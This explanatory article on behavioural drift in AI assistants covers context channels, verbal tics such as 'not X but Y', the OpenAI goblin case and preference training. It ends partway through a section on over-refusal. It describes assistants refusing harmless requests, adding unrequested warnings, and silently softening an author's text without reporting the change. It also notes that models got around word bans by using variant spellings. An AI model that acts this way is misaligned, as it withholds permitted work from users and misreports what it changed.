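# How language models acquire habits of style, caution and editing that no prompt asks for

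## What is behavioural drift, and what can change between two sessions?

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how an AI system tends to respond to the same kind of request, beyond its ordinary variation from one run to the next. People who work for months with assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini often report it. They mostly complain about the assistant's manner, such as its stock phrases and the warnings and edits they didn't ask for.

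An editor might give the same assistant a chapter to tidy every Friday, always with the same instructions, and find that its edits are heavier in autumn than they were in spring. It now writes more sentences of the form "not X but Y", attaches more warnings to harmless passages, and splits more of her writers' long sentences in two. The system lacks most of what a junior colleague would need to pick up habits week by week, even though it appears to have done so.

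The core of such an assistant is a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine these probabilities. The developer sets the weights by training. Pre-training on a vast body of text produces a text predictor, and post-training uses example answers and rewards to turn that predictor into an assistant. The weights stay fixed in everyday use, so anything particular to the editor has to reach the model as text. The context is all the text that goes into the model before it answers. It begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions of the provider or the application's developer, which the user often cannot see. Some products also have a memory feature, software that stores facts or summaries from past sessions and puts them into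 the context of later ones. The earlier turns of the current session (one conversation, also called a thread) come next, and the request itself comes last.

Even within one conversation, a language model depends on being sent the earlier text again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, calls the interface "stateless", meaning that the programmer's software normally sends the full conversation with each new message. Each answer then becomes part of the next input, according to Anthropic's guide to context windows. Programmers can also write earlier replies themselves and include them in the history as Claude's. Anthropic is testing an option to store the conversation on its own servers, but a stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, concludes more generally that no information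 persists in the model between calls and that users cannot change its weights by talking to it.

A model with fixed weights and an empty context carries nothing over from last Friday's session. If its behaviour this Friday differs in a lasting way, something has changed in the model, the text around the editor's request, or the way the provider runs the model.

### The channels through which a change can enter

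The possibilities fit into one line:

*y* ~ *p*(*y* | *w*, *s*, *m*, *h*, *x*; *θ*)

The answer *y* is a random draw from a probability distribution that depends on the weights *w*, the system prompt *s*, the memory text *m*, the earlier turns *h*, the request *x* and the serving settings *θ*. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

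Opening a new thread empties *h*. If the other terms are the same as last week, both weeks' answers come from the same distribution, and any difference between them is due to chance. Behaviour has drifted only if at least one of those terms has changed.

| Term | What it holds | Does a new thread clear it? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (*w*) | The trained model | No | The provider; users can at most choose a model by name |
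| System prompt (*s*) | Standing instructions of the provider or developer | No; the new thread gets the current version | The provider or developer |
| Custom instructions (part of *s*) | Standing wishes that the user has typed into the settings | No | The user |
| Memory (*m*) | Facts and summaries from past sessions | No, if the feature is on | The memory software, within the controls the product offers |
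| Earlier turns (*h*) | Messages, answers, files, search results, inserted reminders | Yes | The user and the application |
| Request (*x*) | This week's task and its wording | The user writes a new one | The user |
| Serving settings (*θ*) | Temperature, reasoning effort, treatment of long histories | No, unless the setting belongs to one session | Mostly the provider |

Custom instructions have their own row because they belong to the user but still carry over to a new thread. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* explains that they apply to all chats at once and that the user can edit or delete them at any time. Earlier turns can also contain text that the user never wrote. Anthropic's interface lets an application add a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the system prompt at the top. Starting a new thread removes that message, but the application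 can insert it again.

The weights stay fixed only while the provider serves the same model. Many products use a model alias, a name that the provider can point at a newer version. The model can also change in the middle of a task. In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), a fiction writer describes asking Claude Fable 5 about the biology of an invented alien, after which the app moved the conversation to another model, Opus 4.8.

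Chance alone can make a model's answers differ a good deal. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts to two small models twenty or thirty times each. At a temperature of zero, which many users expect to give identical answers, the number of distinct answers from gpt-4o-mini was still about 24% of the number of runs. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run gave a new text. Nicholson calls this "baseline behavioural drift", but under the definition used here it is ordinary variation. The measure counts any change of wording as a difference, even if the meaning stays the same.

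The request changes between sessions more than users tend to realise. Our editor sends a different chapter every week, perhaps with a slightly different covering note. In Nicholson's test, small changes of wording, such as synonyms, raised the share of distinct answers at temperature zero from 24% to 57%.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) compares how much chatbots' scores change with the order of a list and with time. Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions of US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days, always in a new temporary chat so that earlier conversations could not influence the scores. For the Claude and Gemini configurations, two runs of an identical prompt on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. He shuffled the list from one day to the next, and the difference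 between days was larger by 0.08 to 0.20 points across all five configurations, an increase he attributes mainly to the shuffling. Another 24 days added only about as much as the shuffling, 0.06 to 0.14 points, except in Mistral's chatbot, where the difference rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because the provider changed the service in mid-month. These are scores on political questions, and phrasing may behave differently, but the result is what one would expect if nothing accumulates inside the model.

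### Every model has a style of its own

The editor may have been writing "not X but Y" sentences from the start. A default habit is a tendency that a model shows with an empty context. There is strong evidence that models have enough of these habits to make their writing recognisable.

In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, a linguist compared short texts on diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. She used the Delta method, which measures the distance between texts by how often they use common words. A smaller distance makes a shared author more likely. A sample of ChatGPT's texts had a distance of 0.92 from the rest of ChatGPT's texts and 1.49 from Gemini's. ChatGPT wrote "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the reverse.

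Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts by source, on answers from five chat models. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Shuffling the words in each answer barely lowered the accuracy, so much of what identifies a model is its choice of words. In a separate test with four smaller models, an instruction to write in plain text reduced accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Sun and colleagues also tried to tell apart texts that one model had produced under different sampling methods. The best accuracy was 59.6%, where guessing would give 50%. That test used a single small model, but it suggests that a change in a sampling setting such as temperature is unlikely to explain why a model starts to favour a new phrase.

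The most recent study used leading models instead of a specially trained classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave these models one unlabelled story, news article or op-ed at a time and asked which model had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, including texts from two models released after it. According to the reasons it gave, each company's models have a house style. GPT models hedge their claims and rely on aphorisms and balanced antitheses (close relatives of "not X but Y"), Claude concedes a point to the other side before countering it, and Gemini uses many intensifiers and clichés.

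Opus 5.5 did much worse on texts from the other eight developers. It identified the right developer for only 20% of them, and it attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. It named the exact version for only 5.8% of all texts, and for none by models from 2026. Successive versions of a model evidently resemble each other, which is one reason a user may not notice when the provider replaces the model.

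The style of a new version is also hard to predict. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in December 2023 that training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style and refusal behaviour, according to Fortune (2024).

### Four things that users call drift

The word covers several different events, and a user sees much the same thing on the screen in each case.

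Once users have learned to recognise a habit, they may notice it more often even if the model produces it exactly as often as before. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Most annoying habit, can I make it stop?*, collects complaints about sentences such as "You're not confused, you're seeking clarity." One contributor, who uses ChatGPT to edit a long work in Arabic, describes finding the pattern and then seeing it everywhere. The last person to reply says the same about posts all over the internet. Only a count over old and new transcripts would distinguish this effect from drift.

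A shift within one session comes from the earlier turns, so a new thread should undo it. One user's report on the same forum, *Silent Persona Reversion and Instructional Memory Failure During Extended Session*, describes an assistant that followed detailed rules on tone and banned phrases for dozens of exchanges and then began to break them. A post on the blog slhck.info (2026) lists Claude's stock phrases, such as "Honest caveat", and its writer finds that they become more frequent the longer Claude has been reasoning and using tools. He also gives an example of the same jargon after a single turn, which suggests that at least part of it is a default habit. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, found a drift signal in all three sessions used for a cross-check.

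Starting a new thread will not undo a change in behaviour that is carried between sessions, in the memory text or another file the application loads each time. Suppose an editor once worked on a children's book and asked for short sentences, and the memory feature stored "prefers short sentences". Every later thread would begin with that note, whatever the book, so the assistant would seem to have developed a taste for short sentences.

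Users also complain of the opposite, that a standing instruction fails to carry over. In *Why does personalization work perfectly one day and get ignored the next?*, a ChatGPT user reports correcting the same lapses day after day despite clear custom instructions. This can happen even if nothing changed overnight, because an instruction makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. One writer in the thread on "You're not X" sentences had banned them in the settings, the project instructions and an uploaded style guide, and estimated that this worked about 75% of the time. At that rate, some days will go better than others by chance.

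The fourth possibility is that the provider has changed the model, the system prompt or the serving settings. In April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported weeks of complaints that Claude had got worse; a senior director at the chip maker AMD wrote that it "has regressed". About a week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its coding assistant and related products. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, a bug was discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers. These are changes to *θ*, *h* and *s* respectively in the notation above. The users were right that something had changed, though none of the three changes altered the weights. Anthropic said it found the first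 complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

A user's report can therefore be correct about an effect but give little evidence of its cause. The fiction writer in Android Authority found Claude preachier over several weeks in the summer of 2026. It refused outright to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims. When he entered the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, Sonnet 5, it wrote the scenario without objection. He suspects that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards under government pressure. He may be right, but a model that refuses such a request some of the time could also produce one refusal and one success by chance. He had also been switching between several models, one of them newly released.

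This is an anecdote, as are the forum posts, and none of them establishes a cause. Collecting more of them does not solve this. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, gathered 668,063 Reddit posts and found that opinion shifts when companies release models. The share of negative posts fell by an average of 4.4 percentage points around Anthropic's releases and rose by 16 around that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. These figures measure how people feel about a product, which depends on politics, access and expectations as well as on the model's answers.

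The editor's three complaints may also have different causes. The antitheses could be an old default habit, the warnings could have started with a new model version, and the chopped sentences could come from one stored note. Telling these causes apart requires repeated runs and a statistical comparison.

### Three meanings of "no prompt asked for it"

When the editor says that nobody told the assistant to do this, she can vouch only for her own instructions. The behaviour may have another source. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins.

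A model may be following an instruction that the user cannot see. OpenAI added a line against mentioning goblins to the built-in instructions of Codex, its coding assistant, when it tested the model GPT-5.5 there. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces a post that drew attention to the line. Users who did not know about it would have seen the model avoid mentioning certain creatures for no apparent reason. OpenAI has since published a command that removes the line, but this helps only users who know the line exists.

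An instruction can also have effects that its author never intended. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the parts of its system prompt that OpenAI has published called for playful language but not for goblins. Answers in that style made up 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The length limit in Anthropic's coding assistant was meant to curb wordiness, but in one later evaluation it was associated with a 3% drop in performance. A hidden request for brevity could likewise lead an assistant to split an author's long sentences, even though nobody had asked for shorter sentences.

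In the remaining case, the context contains no such instruction. A third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers without the Nerdy prompt, and GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, mentioned goblins more often than the model before it. Since nothing in the context accounts for such a habit, it must come from the weights, and therefore from the training that set them.

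## Where do a model's habits of phrasing come from?

Researchers call such habits verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of studies and user reports, defines a tic as an expression or pattern that keeps recurring largely regardless of what the passage needs. A phrase can recur often without being a tic. Recipe writers repeat "until golden brown" because cooks need to know when to stop, so a fair test compares a model's writing with human writing for the same purpose and readers.

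A model could pick up a tic at several points in training. In pre-training, it absorbs the phrasing of its source texts. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It continues with preference training, which steers the model towards answers that people or other models have judged better. Much of the research on tics focuses on preference training, because it can turn a preference that raters hardly notice they have into an obvious habit.

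### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Preference training starts from preference data, pairs of answers to the same request in which a person or a model has marked one as better. From these pairs the developer usually trains a reward model, which gives any single answer a score, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the text from degenerating into whatever odd strings happen to score well. Training therefore looks for the distribution *p*₁ that maximises

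average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* · KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*₀)

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to request *x*, and *p*₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible *p*₁ has an exact form:

*p*₁(*y* | *x*) = *p*₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

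The term *Z*(*x*) only scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The objective equals *β* log *Z*(*x*) minus *β* times the divergence between *p*₁ and the distribution on the right-hand side. Only the divergence depends on *p*₁, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are the same, so the distribution on the right-hand side is the optimum.

Suppose a phrase appears in 5% of the starting model's answers, and answers that contain it score 1.5*β* higher than otherwise equal answers. Training multiplies the weight of those answers by e^1.5, about 4.48, which raises it from 0.05 to 0.224. The other answers keep their weight of 0.95, so the phrase's new share is 0.224/(0.224 + 0.95), or about 19%. If the developer starts another round from the trained model with the same bonus, the share rises to about 51%, and a third round brings it to 83%.

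The human preference behind a model's overused words can be very slight. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had one of Meta's small Llama models write hundreds of versions of each of 50 scientific abstracts. They picked 30 pairs of versions, nearly equal in length, in which one contained many of the words the model tends to overuse and the other contained few. Their 400 raters came from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often recruit for this work. The raters preferred the version with more of these words in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that passed the quality checks.

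In the usual statistical model of such choices, people pick the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the difference in scores. A win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a *d* of about 0.096. With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, this difference would multiply the odds of a phrase by 2.6, raising it from 5% of answers to 12%. This is a rough estimate. Juzek and Ward's pairs differed in many words at once, so the bonus for any single word would be smaller, and real training doesn't reach the exact optimum.

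This procedure scores one answer to one request, so it doesn't account for how often the reader has already seen the phrase or how annoying the repetition has become. A rater comparing two answers can only judge whether the phrase works there. Raters who are tired of the phrase can mark it down, but the reward model would then learn to penalise every use, including apt ones, because a score for a single answer cannot represent "fine in one answer out of twenty".

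Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, conjecture that this is how models came to overuse antithesis. They studied the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language technology. Two of them labelled sentences from 2019 and 2026 without knowing the source. In a sample from 2026, one found 11.5% of the uses annoying and the other 8.3%. Most single uses therefore annoyed neither reader, but a 2026 paper contains eight on average. If each use annoys a reader with a fixed probability *p*, a paper with *k* uses contains at least one annoying use with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. On this estimate, 51% of the papers would annoy the first reader at least once, and 42% would annoy the second. The two seldom agreed on which sentences were annoying.

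### From "delve" to whole constructions

The first tic to attract serious study was the verb "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) listed many possible causes for the sudden spread of "delve" and "intricate" through scientific abstracts, including the training algorithm, human feedback and settings such as temperature. In their later study, Juzek and Ward had two versions of one Llama model, from before and after post-training, continue the first halves of 9,853 human-written medical abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier version did, and 813 of these were also more frequent than in the abstracts' real second halves. Post-training clearly changed the vocabulary, but it also included supervised examples and safety training, so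 the comparison can't show that human preferences were the cause.

The editor's "not X but Y" has a close counterpart in Mandarin, *bushi X, ershi Y*. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted it in 5,285 answers by five commercial models to Chinese prompts. The models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, which is 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate of 0.94 in human texts. The human texts answered different prompts, so these ratios are approximate.

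Peng and colleagues also asked whether each use was needed. Telling someone that the bottleneck is "not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps if she has just replaced the CPU and seen no improvement. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, or the answer has already ruled it out, "not the CPU" is unneeded. Of 307 uses by the models, only 1.3% were wrong, but 52.8% were unneeded in this sense, compared with 33.3% of 33 uses by human writers. Unneeded uses that repeated an earlier point typically came near the end of an answer, and about a third of them followed the opening of a summary.

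Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the models' uses, and people reviewed its labels. OpenAI's Codex labelled the human writers' uses, but people did not review those labels. Two annotators with a background in linguistics independently labelled 100 of the cases and agreed on only 77. It is evidently hard to tell a needed contrast from an unneeded one, so 52.8% is best taken as "roughly half".

The excess may also be confined to certain kinds of writing. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the clipped "Not X. Y" in texts by three Claude models of different sizes. The models used these forms 33.5 times per 10,000 words in speeches, compared with 14.9 in human speeches, most of them from the nineteenth or early twentieth century. In informal answers to questions, the models used them less than people did, at 1.3 times per 10,000 words compared with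 8.2. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. Still, an editor could find the habit absent or persistent in the same model, depending on what the editor gives it to write.

### Do raters and reward models favour these forms?

Peng and colleagues rewrote each answer in their sample in two ways, once with the order reversed ("Y, not X") and once with only the positive claim, and scored all versions with five public reward models. For the unneeded uses, three of the models scored the original above the reversed version in 68% to 77% of untied comparisons. A fourth leaned weakly the same way, and the fifth more often scored the reversed version higher. The first three models' lean toward the original was just as strong in pairs separately rated equal in general quality, though there were only 57 to 67 such pairs for each model.

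Developers increasingly use language models as judges too, and Peng and colleagues tested two of them. On a scale where 0.5 means a tie, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the original, which included the contrast, an average of 0.63 against the version with only the positive claim. The average was practically the same whether or not the context called for the contrast. GPT-6.1-sol had a weaker preference, at 0.52 when the contrast was uncalled for, and context made just as little difference to its scores. One answer about the footballer Lionel Messi's World Cup title rejected the idea that he had merely won, which nobody had suggested. Claude called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still chose it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

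Zamaraeva and colleagues found a similar lean in English, toward "rather than". Its rate rose from 0.134 per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 to 0.993 in 1,821 papers from 2026, while "instead of", which means nearly the same thing, became rarer. To test whether models could be responsible, they had several write full papers from the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used "rather than" no more often than the original papers, but more recent commercial models used it much more. GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol used it in every paper, at 1.62 and 1.98 per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals. Three recent Claude models, tested on a smaller set, used it between 0.72 and 0.89 times per 1,000 words.

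They then looked for its origin in three ways. First, they compared the chosen and rejected answers in four public collections of preference data, holding answer length constant. In the two collections rated by people, an answer with "rather than" had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of being chosen. In the two rated by OpenAI's models, the figures were 1.09 and 0.99, so human raters favored answers with the phrase at least as much as the automatic raters did. However, they controlled only for length, and "rather than" may simply be more common in careful answers.

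Four reward models from one family scored 424 sentences from papers with and without their "rather than" clause, and gave the full sentence the higher score in 76% to 89% of cases. Much of the gain in score came from length, since a clause of the same length with no contrast produced more than half of it. The original sentence still scored higher than the one with the substitute clause in 67% to 71% of cases. The remaining difference could be due to the contrast or to the content of the clause.

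The last test concerns honesty, which developers commonly ask raters to reward. The researchers who built a public collection of 256,000 answers by models from 2023 assigned the models' instructions at random and recorded which one each model received. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, and lowered the odds of the emphatic "not only X but Y" by 32%. Because the assignment was random, these differences are causal effects of the instruction. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that naming a stronger claim and declining it is an easy way to make a text look careful. The experiment tested only instructions in the prompt, and training on honesty ratings might have a different effect.

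### Do open training recipes raise the rate?

If preference training causes the tic, the tic should become more frequent during it. Commercial developers don't release the intermediate versions of their models, but some open projects do. The two studies, both from October 2026, reach different conclusions about these intermediate versions.

Peng and colleagues tested twelve versions of models from five open families. In all five, their Mandarin construction became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning. For two families, including Tülu 3, they also had a version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. In both, the rate rose again after DPO. Zamaraeva and colleagues had Tülu 3 write papers from 2019 abstracts and found 0.04 uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words after fine-tuning, 0.09 after DPO and 0.04 in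 the final model. With 2026 abstracts, the rates at the same stages were 0.44, 0.22 and 0.21. They see no sign that the later stages introduce the habit.

The languages, phrases and tasks differ, so both results could be correct. Zamaraeva and colleagues also had no model version from before fine-tuning, so they couldn't measure the effect of that first step. But the increases that Peng and colleagues report are small and fragile. When they leave out answers cut off at the length limit, the change at the fine-tuning step reverses in one family, OLMo 2. The public preference data for Tülu 3 has about 272,000 pairs, in which 86 chosen answers and 75 rejected ones contained the construction. This difference, and a similar one for OLMo 2, disappears once they adjust for length and the proportion of Chinese text.

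Ten of their twelve open models also used the construction at most about half as often as the human texts. These public recipes may change the rate, but they don't produce the habit that readers of commercial models complain about. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the cause lies in the commercial developers' preference data and objectives. They call their evidence indirect, and most of the commercial models with high rates are also newer than Tülu 3. Settling the question would require training the same model several times and changing only how often the construction appears in the preferred answers, as Peng and colleagues propose.

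### Em dashes as leftover formatting

Some tics may begin earlier, in pre-training. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, suggests this origin for the em dash, the long dash that many readers treat as a sign of machine writing. Much of the well-organised text on the web is in Markdown, a notation that uses dashes and other symbols to mark lists, headings and breaks. On this theory, models learn to put a dash wherever one thought ends and another begins. When told to write plain prose, they drop the headings and bullet points but keep the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation.

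Freeburg asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to use flowing prose and no Markdown. The instruction removed nearly all the visible formatting from every model's essays, but GPT-4.1 fell only from 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words to 9.1, and DeepSeek V3 from 7.0 to 5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 9.1 to 0.2, and two Llama models used none with or without the instruction. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2, ranging from 0.3 to 17.1.

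The theory fits GPT-4.1 better than Claude, since the instruction about formatting removed almost all of Claude's dashes. It also doesn't explain why Llama models, which presumably learned from much the same web, use none. Freeburg argues that pre-training supplies the tendency and post-training strengthens or weakens it. He cites a Llama model that produced four dashes in 8,186 words before post-training and none afterwards. Four dashes are weak evidence, and Freeburg acknowledges that a theory covering both high and low rates is hard to refute. Rival explanations include the many dashes in digitised nineteenth-century books and raters' preference for prose that sounds educated. The experiment does establish that the developer's post-training largely determines how strong the habit is. OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 used 1.4 dashes per 1,000 words without any instruction.

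### The goblin case

All these researchers had to infer the causes from outside. When OpenAI's models began using goblins in many of their metaphors, the company could inspect its own rewards and training data. Its April 2026 account is therefore unusually direct evidence of how a verbal habit arises.

The first signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI has not published absolute rates, so "goblin" could have started out in one answer in a thousand or one in a million.

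With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures increased again, and this time OpenAI noticed that they clustered in the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. If both percentages describe the same set of responses over the same period, Nerdy responses contained on average about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses did ((66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5)). Because this figure counts mentions, one answer that uses the word five times counts as much as five answers that use it once. Some of the gap could also come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games.

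The playful style prompt explains only part of the pattern. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This percentage shows how consistent the bias was across datasets, but not how large the bonus was, which we would need for the formula above.

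The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. At the exact optimum of the formula, which treats every request separately, it would not change other answers. But a real model uses the same weights for every request, so training on one kind tends to affect the rest. OpenAI found that, over the course of training, the mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion as those with it.

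The tic also spread through the training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training, and OpenAI describes how this created a loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic. The tic then becomes more frequent in the outputs the model produces during training. Some of these outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained on them produces the tic even more readily. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

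OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data that contained the words. Goblins became less frequent in GPT-5.4 once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the goblins persisted in that model. The stopgap was the line in Codex's instructions, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes in full. It forbids talk of the six creatures named above, or any other animal, unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

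OpenAI didn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether it would still mention goblins, and it says only that its evidence suggests the habit spread from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones. Still, its account shows both the bonus in the reward and the habit in the answers, which no outside study of a commercial model has been able to do.

Goblins can pass from one model to the next because the words appear in the examples. Some experiments suggest that a trait can also pass through text that never mentions it. In the original 2025 demonstration, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, Cloud and colleagues told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on the numbers alone, sometimes acquired the obsession and produced remarks such as "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably with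 OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in two small open models. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Nobody knows how much this kind of transfer contributes to everyday tics.

### How to get rid of a phrase

The simplest remedy is to forbid the phrase in the prompt, but how well this works depends heavily on the model. Freeburg added "Do not use em dashes" to the instruction against Markdown and tested it on four models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped using them completely. GPT-4.1 fell from 11.5 dashes per 1,000 words without instructions to 3.9, and DeepSeek V3 fell from 8.7 to 1.6. Boggia reports that a one-line instruction in Italian cut "not X but Y" and similar constructions by between half and nearly three-quarters. Such a ban doesn't change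 the model's weights, so the tendency remains when the instruction is missing.

Software can also suppress unwanted phrases while the model is writing. A crude version blocks the first word fragment of each phrase. If the model builds "catatonic" from "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" also bans every other word that begins with the fragment "cat". *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that waits until the whole phrase has appeared. The program then goes back to where the phrase began, multiplies the probability of its first fragment by 10^(−10*s*), and lets the model continue from there. The setting *s* ranges from 0 to 1. When it is below 1, a word such as "tapestry" can still appear if the user has asked for an essay about tapestries.

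In tests on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, this method removed every phrase on a list of 8,000 without lowering the quality score GPT-5 assigned. Blocking the first fragment of each phrase on the same list lowered the score to 28 out of 100. Each step back takes time, though, and with long lists the model's output slowed by 69% to 96%. The method also requires control over each step of generation, so people who run an open model can use it, but users of an ordinary chat service can't.

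Retraining avoids the delay. Paech and colleagues turned each of these interventions into a training example that ends just where the phrase would begin and marks the unwanted fragment as worse than several alternatives that would also fit. Their training method limits how far the probabilities for the rest of the model's vocabulary can shift. It removed 83% to 92% of the listed phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. DPO on the same material removed 80% to 82%, and the quality score fell by 6 to 15 points. Ordinary preference training is evidently imprecise for this purpose, even when the preference is explicit. Boggia also used fine-tuning to remove the "not X but Y" family almost completely, with an adjustable setting that brings the rate back up to the human level. He argues that the human rate for each genre is the right target, since good writers use the construction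 too.

OpenAI addressed the goblin problem earlier in the process, by changing the reward and the training examples. Of these remedies, only this one removes the pressure behind the tic, and only the developer can apply it. It works slowly because a model already in training keeps the old habit, as GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI has given no goblin figures for a model trained entirely after the repair. Constructions like "not X but Y" are harder to fix than goblins because the developer can't filter them out without losing the uses that readers need. Peng and colleagues therefore call for rewards that depend on whether the context needs the contrast, which neither of the two judges they tested took into account.

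A tic can also survive a ban in a different form. Paech and colleagues report that in an earlier benchmark, models got around lists of forbidden words by changing the spelling slightly or using closely related forms. Zamaraeva and colleagues expect the same of antithesis, because several constructions can express it. They didn't test a ban, but when GPT-6-sol revised its own papers, it used "rather than" less often and "X, not Y" more often. An editor who forbids "not X but Y" should also count "rather than" and "X, not Y" before deciding that the instruction has worked.

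## Why do models become more cautious than anyone asked?

The editor's second complaint was about warnings. Suppose one of her novelists has written a scene in which a pharmacist poisons her husband. The assistant might decline to edit it, which would be over-refusal, meaning declining or hedging a harmless request. It might edit the scene but add a note that poisoning is dangerous. When the editor asks whether the chapter works, it might reply only that readers will differ. It might also soften the wording, changing "she poisoned him" to "she made a terrible choice". Softening is the easiest of these to miss because the assistant returns a finished text without mentioning the change.

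This caution has two main sources. Training builds some of it into the model's weights. The rest comes from safety measures, often invisible to the user, that the provider applies during a conversation, such as adding instructions or switching to another model.

### How training spreads caution to harmless requests

Post-training usually includes examples of requests that the model should refuse. The model has to learn from them what makes a request harmful, and the easiest clue is often a single alarming word. XSTest, a 2023 benchmark by Röttger and colleagues, measured this with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright.

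A made-up example shows how a model can learn such a rule. Suppose the word "poison" appears in 40% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. If half of the safety examples in training are harmful, then almost 99% of those containing "poison" are harmful, and refusing whenever the word appears is almost always correct. Among real users, perhaps one request in a thousand is harmful. Then only about 7% of the requests that mention poison are harmful, and refusing the other 93% is a mistake. Developers can correct for this by adding harmless requests with alarming words to the training examples.

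Better examples won't remove all needless refusals, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let *q* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of answering a harmful request, and *R* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice when

*q* · *H* > (1 − *q*) · *R*, which is the same as *q* > *R*/(*R* + *H*)

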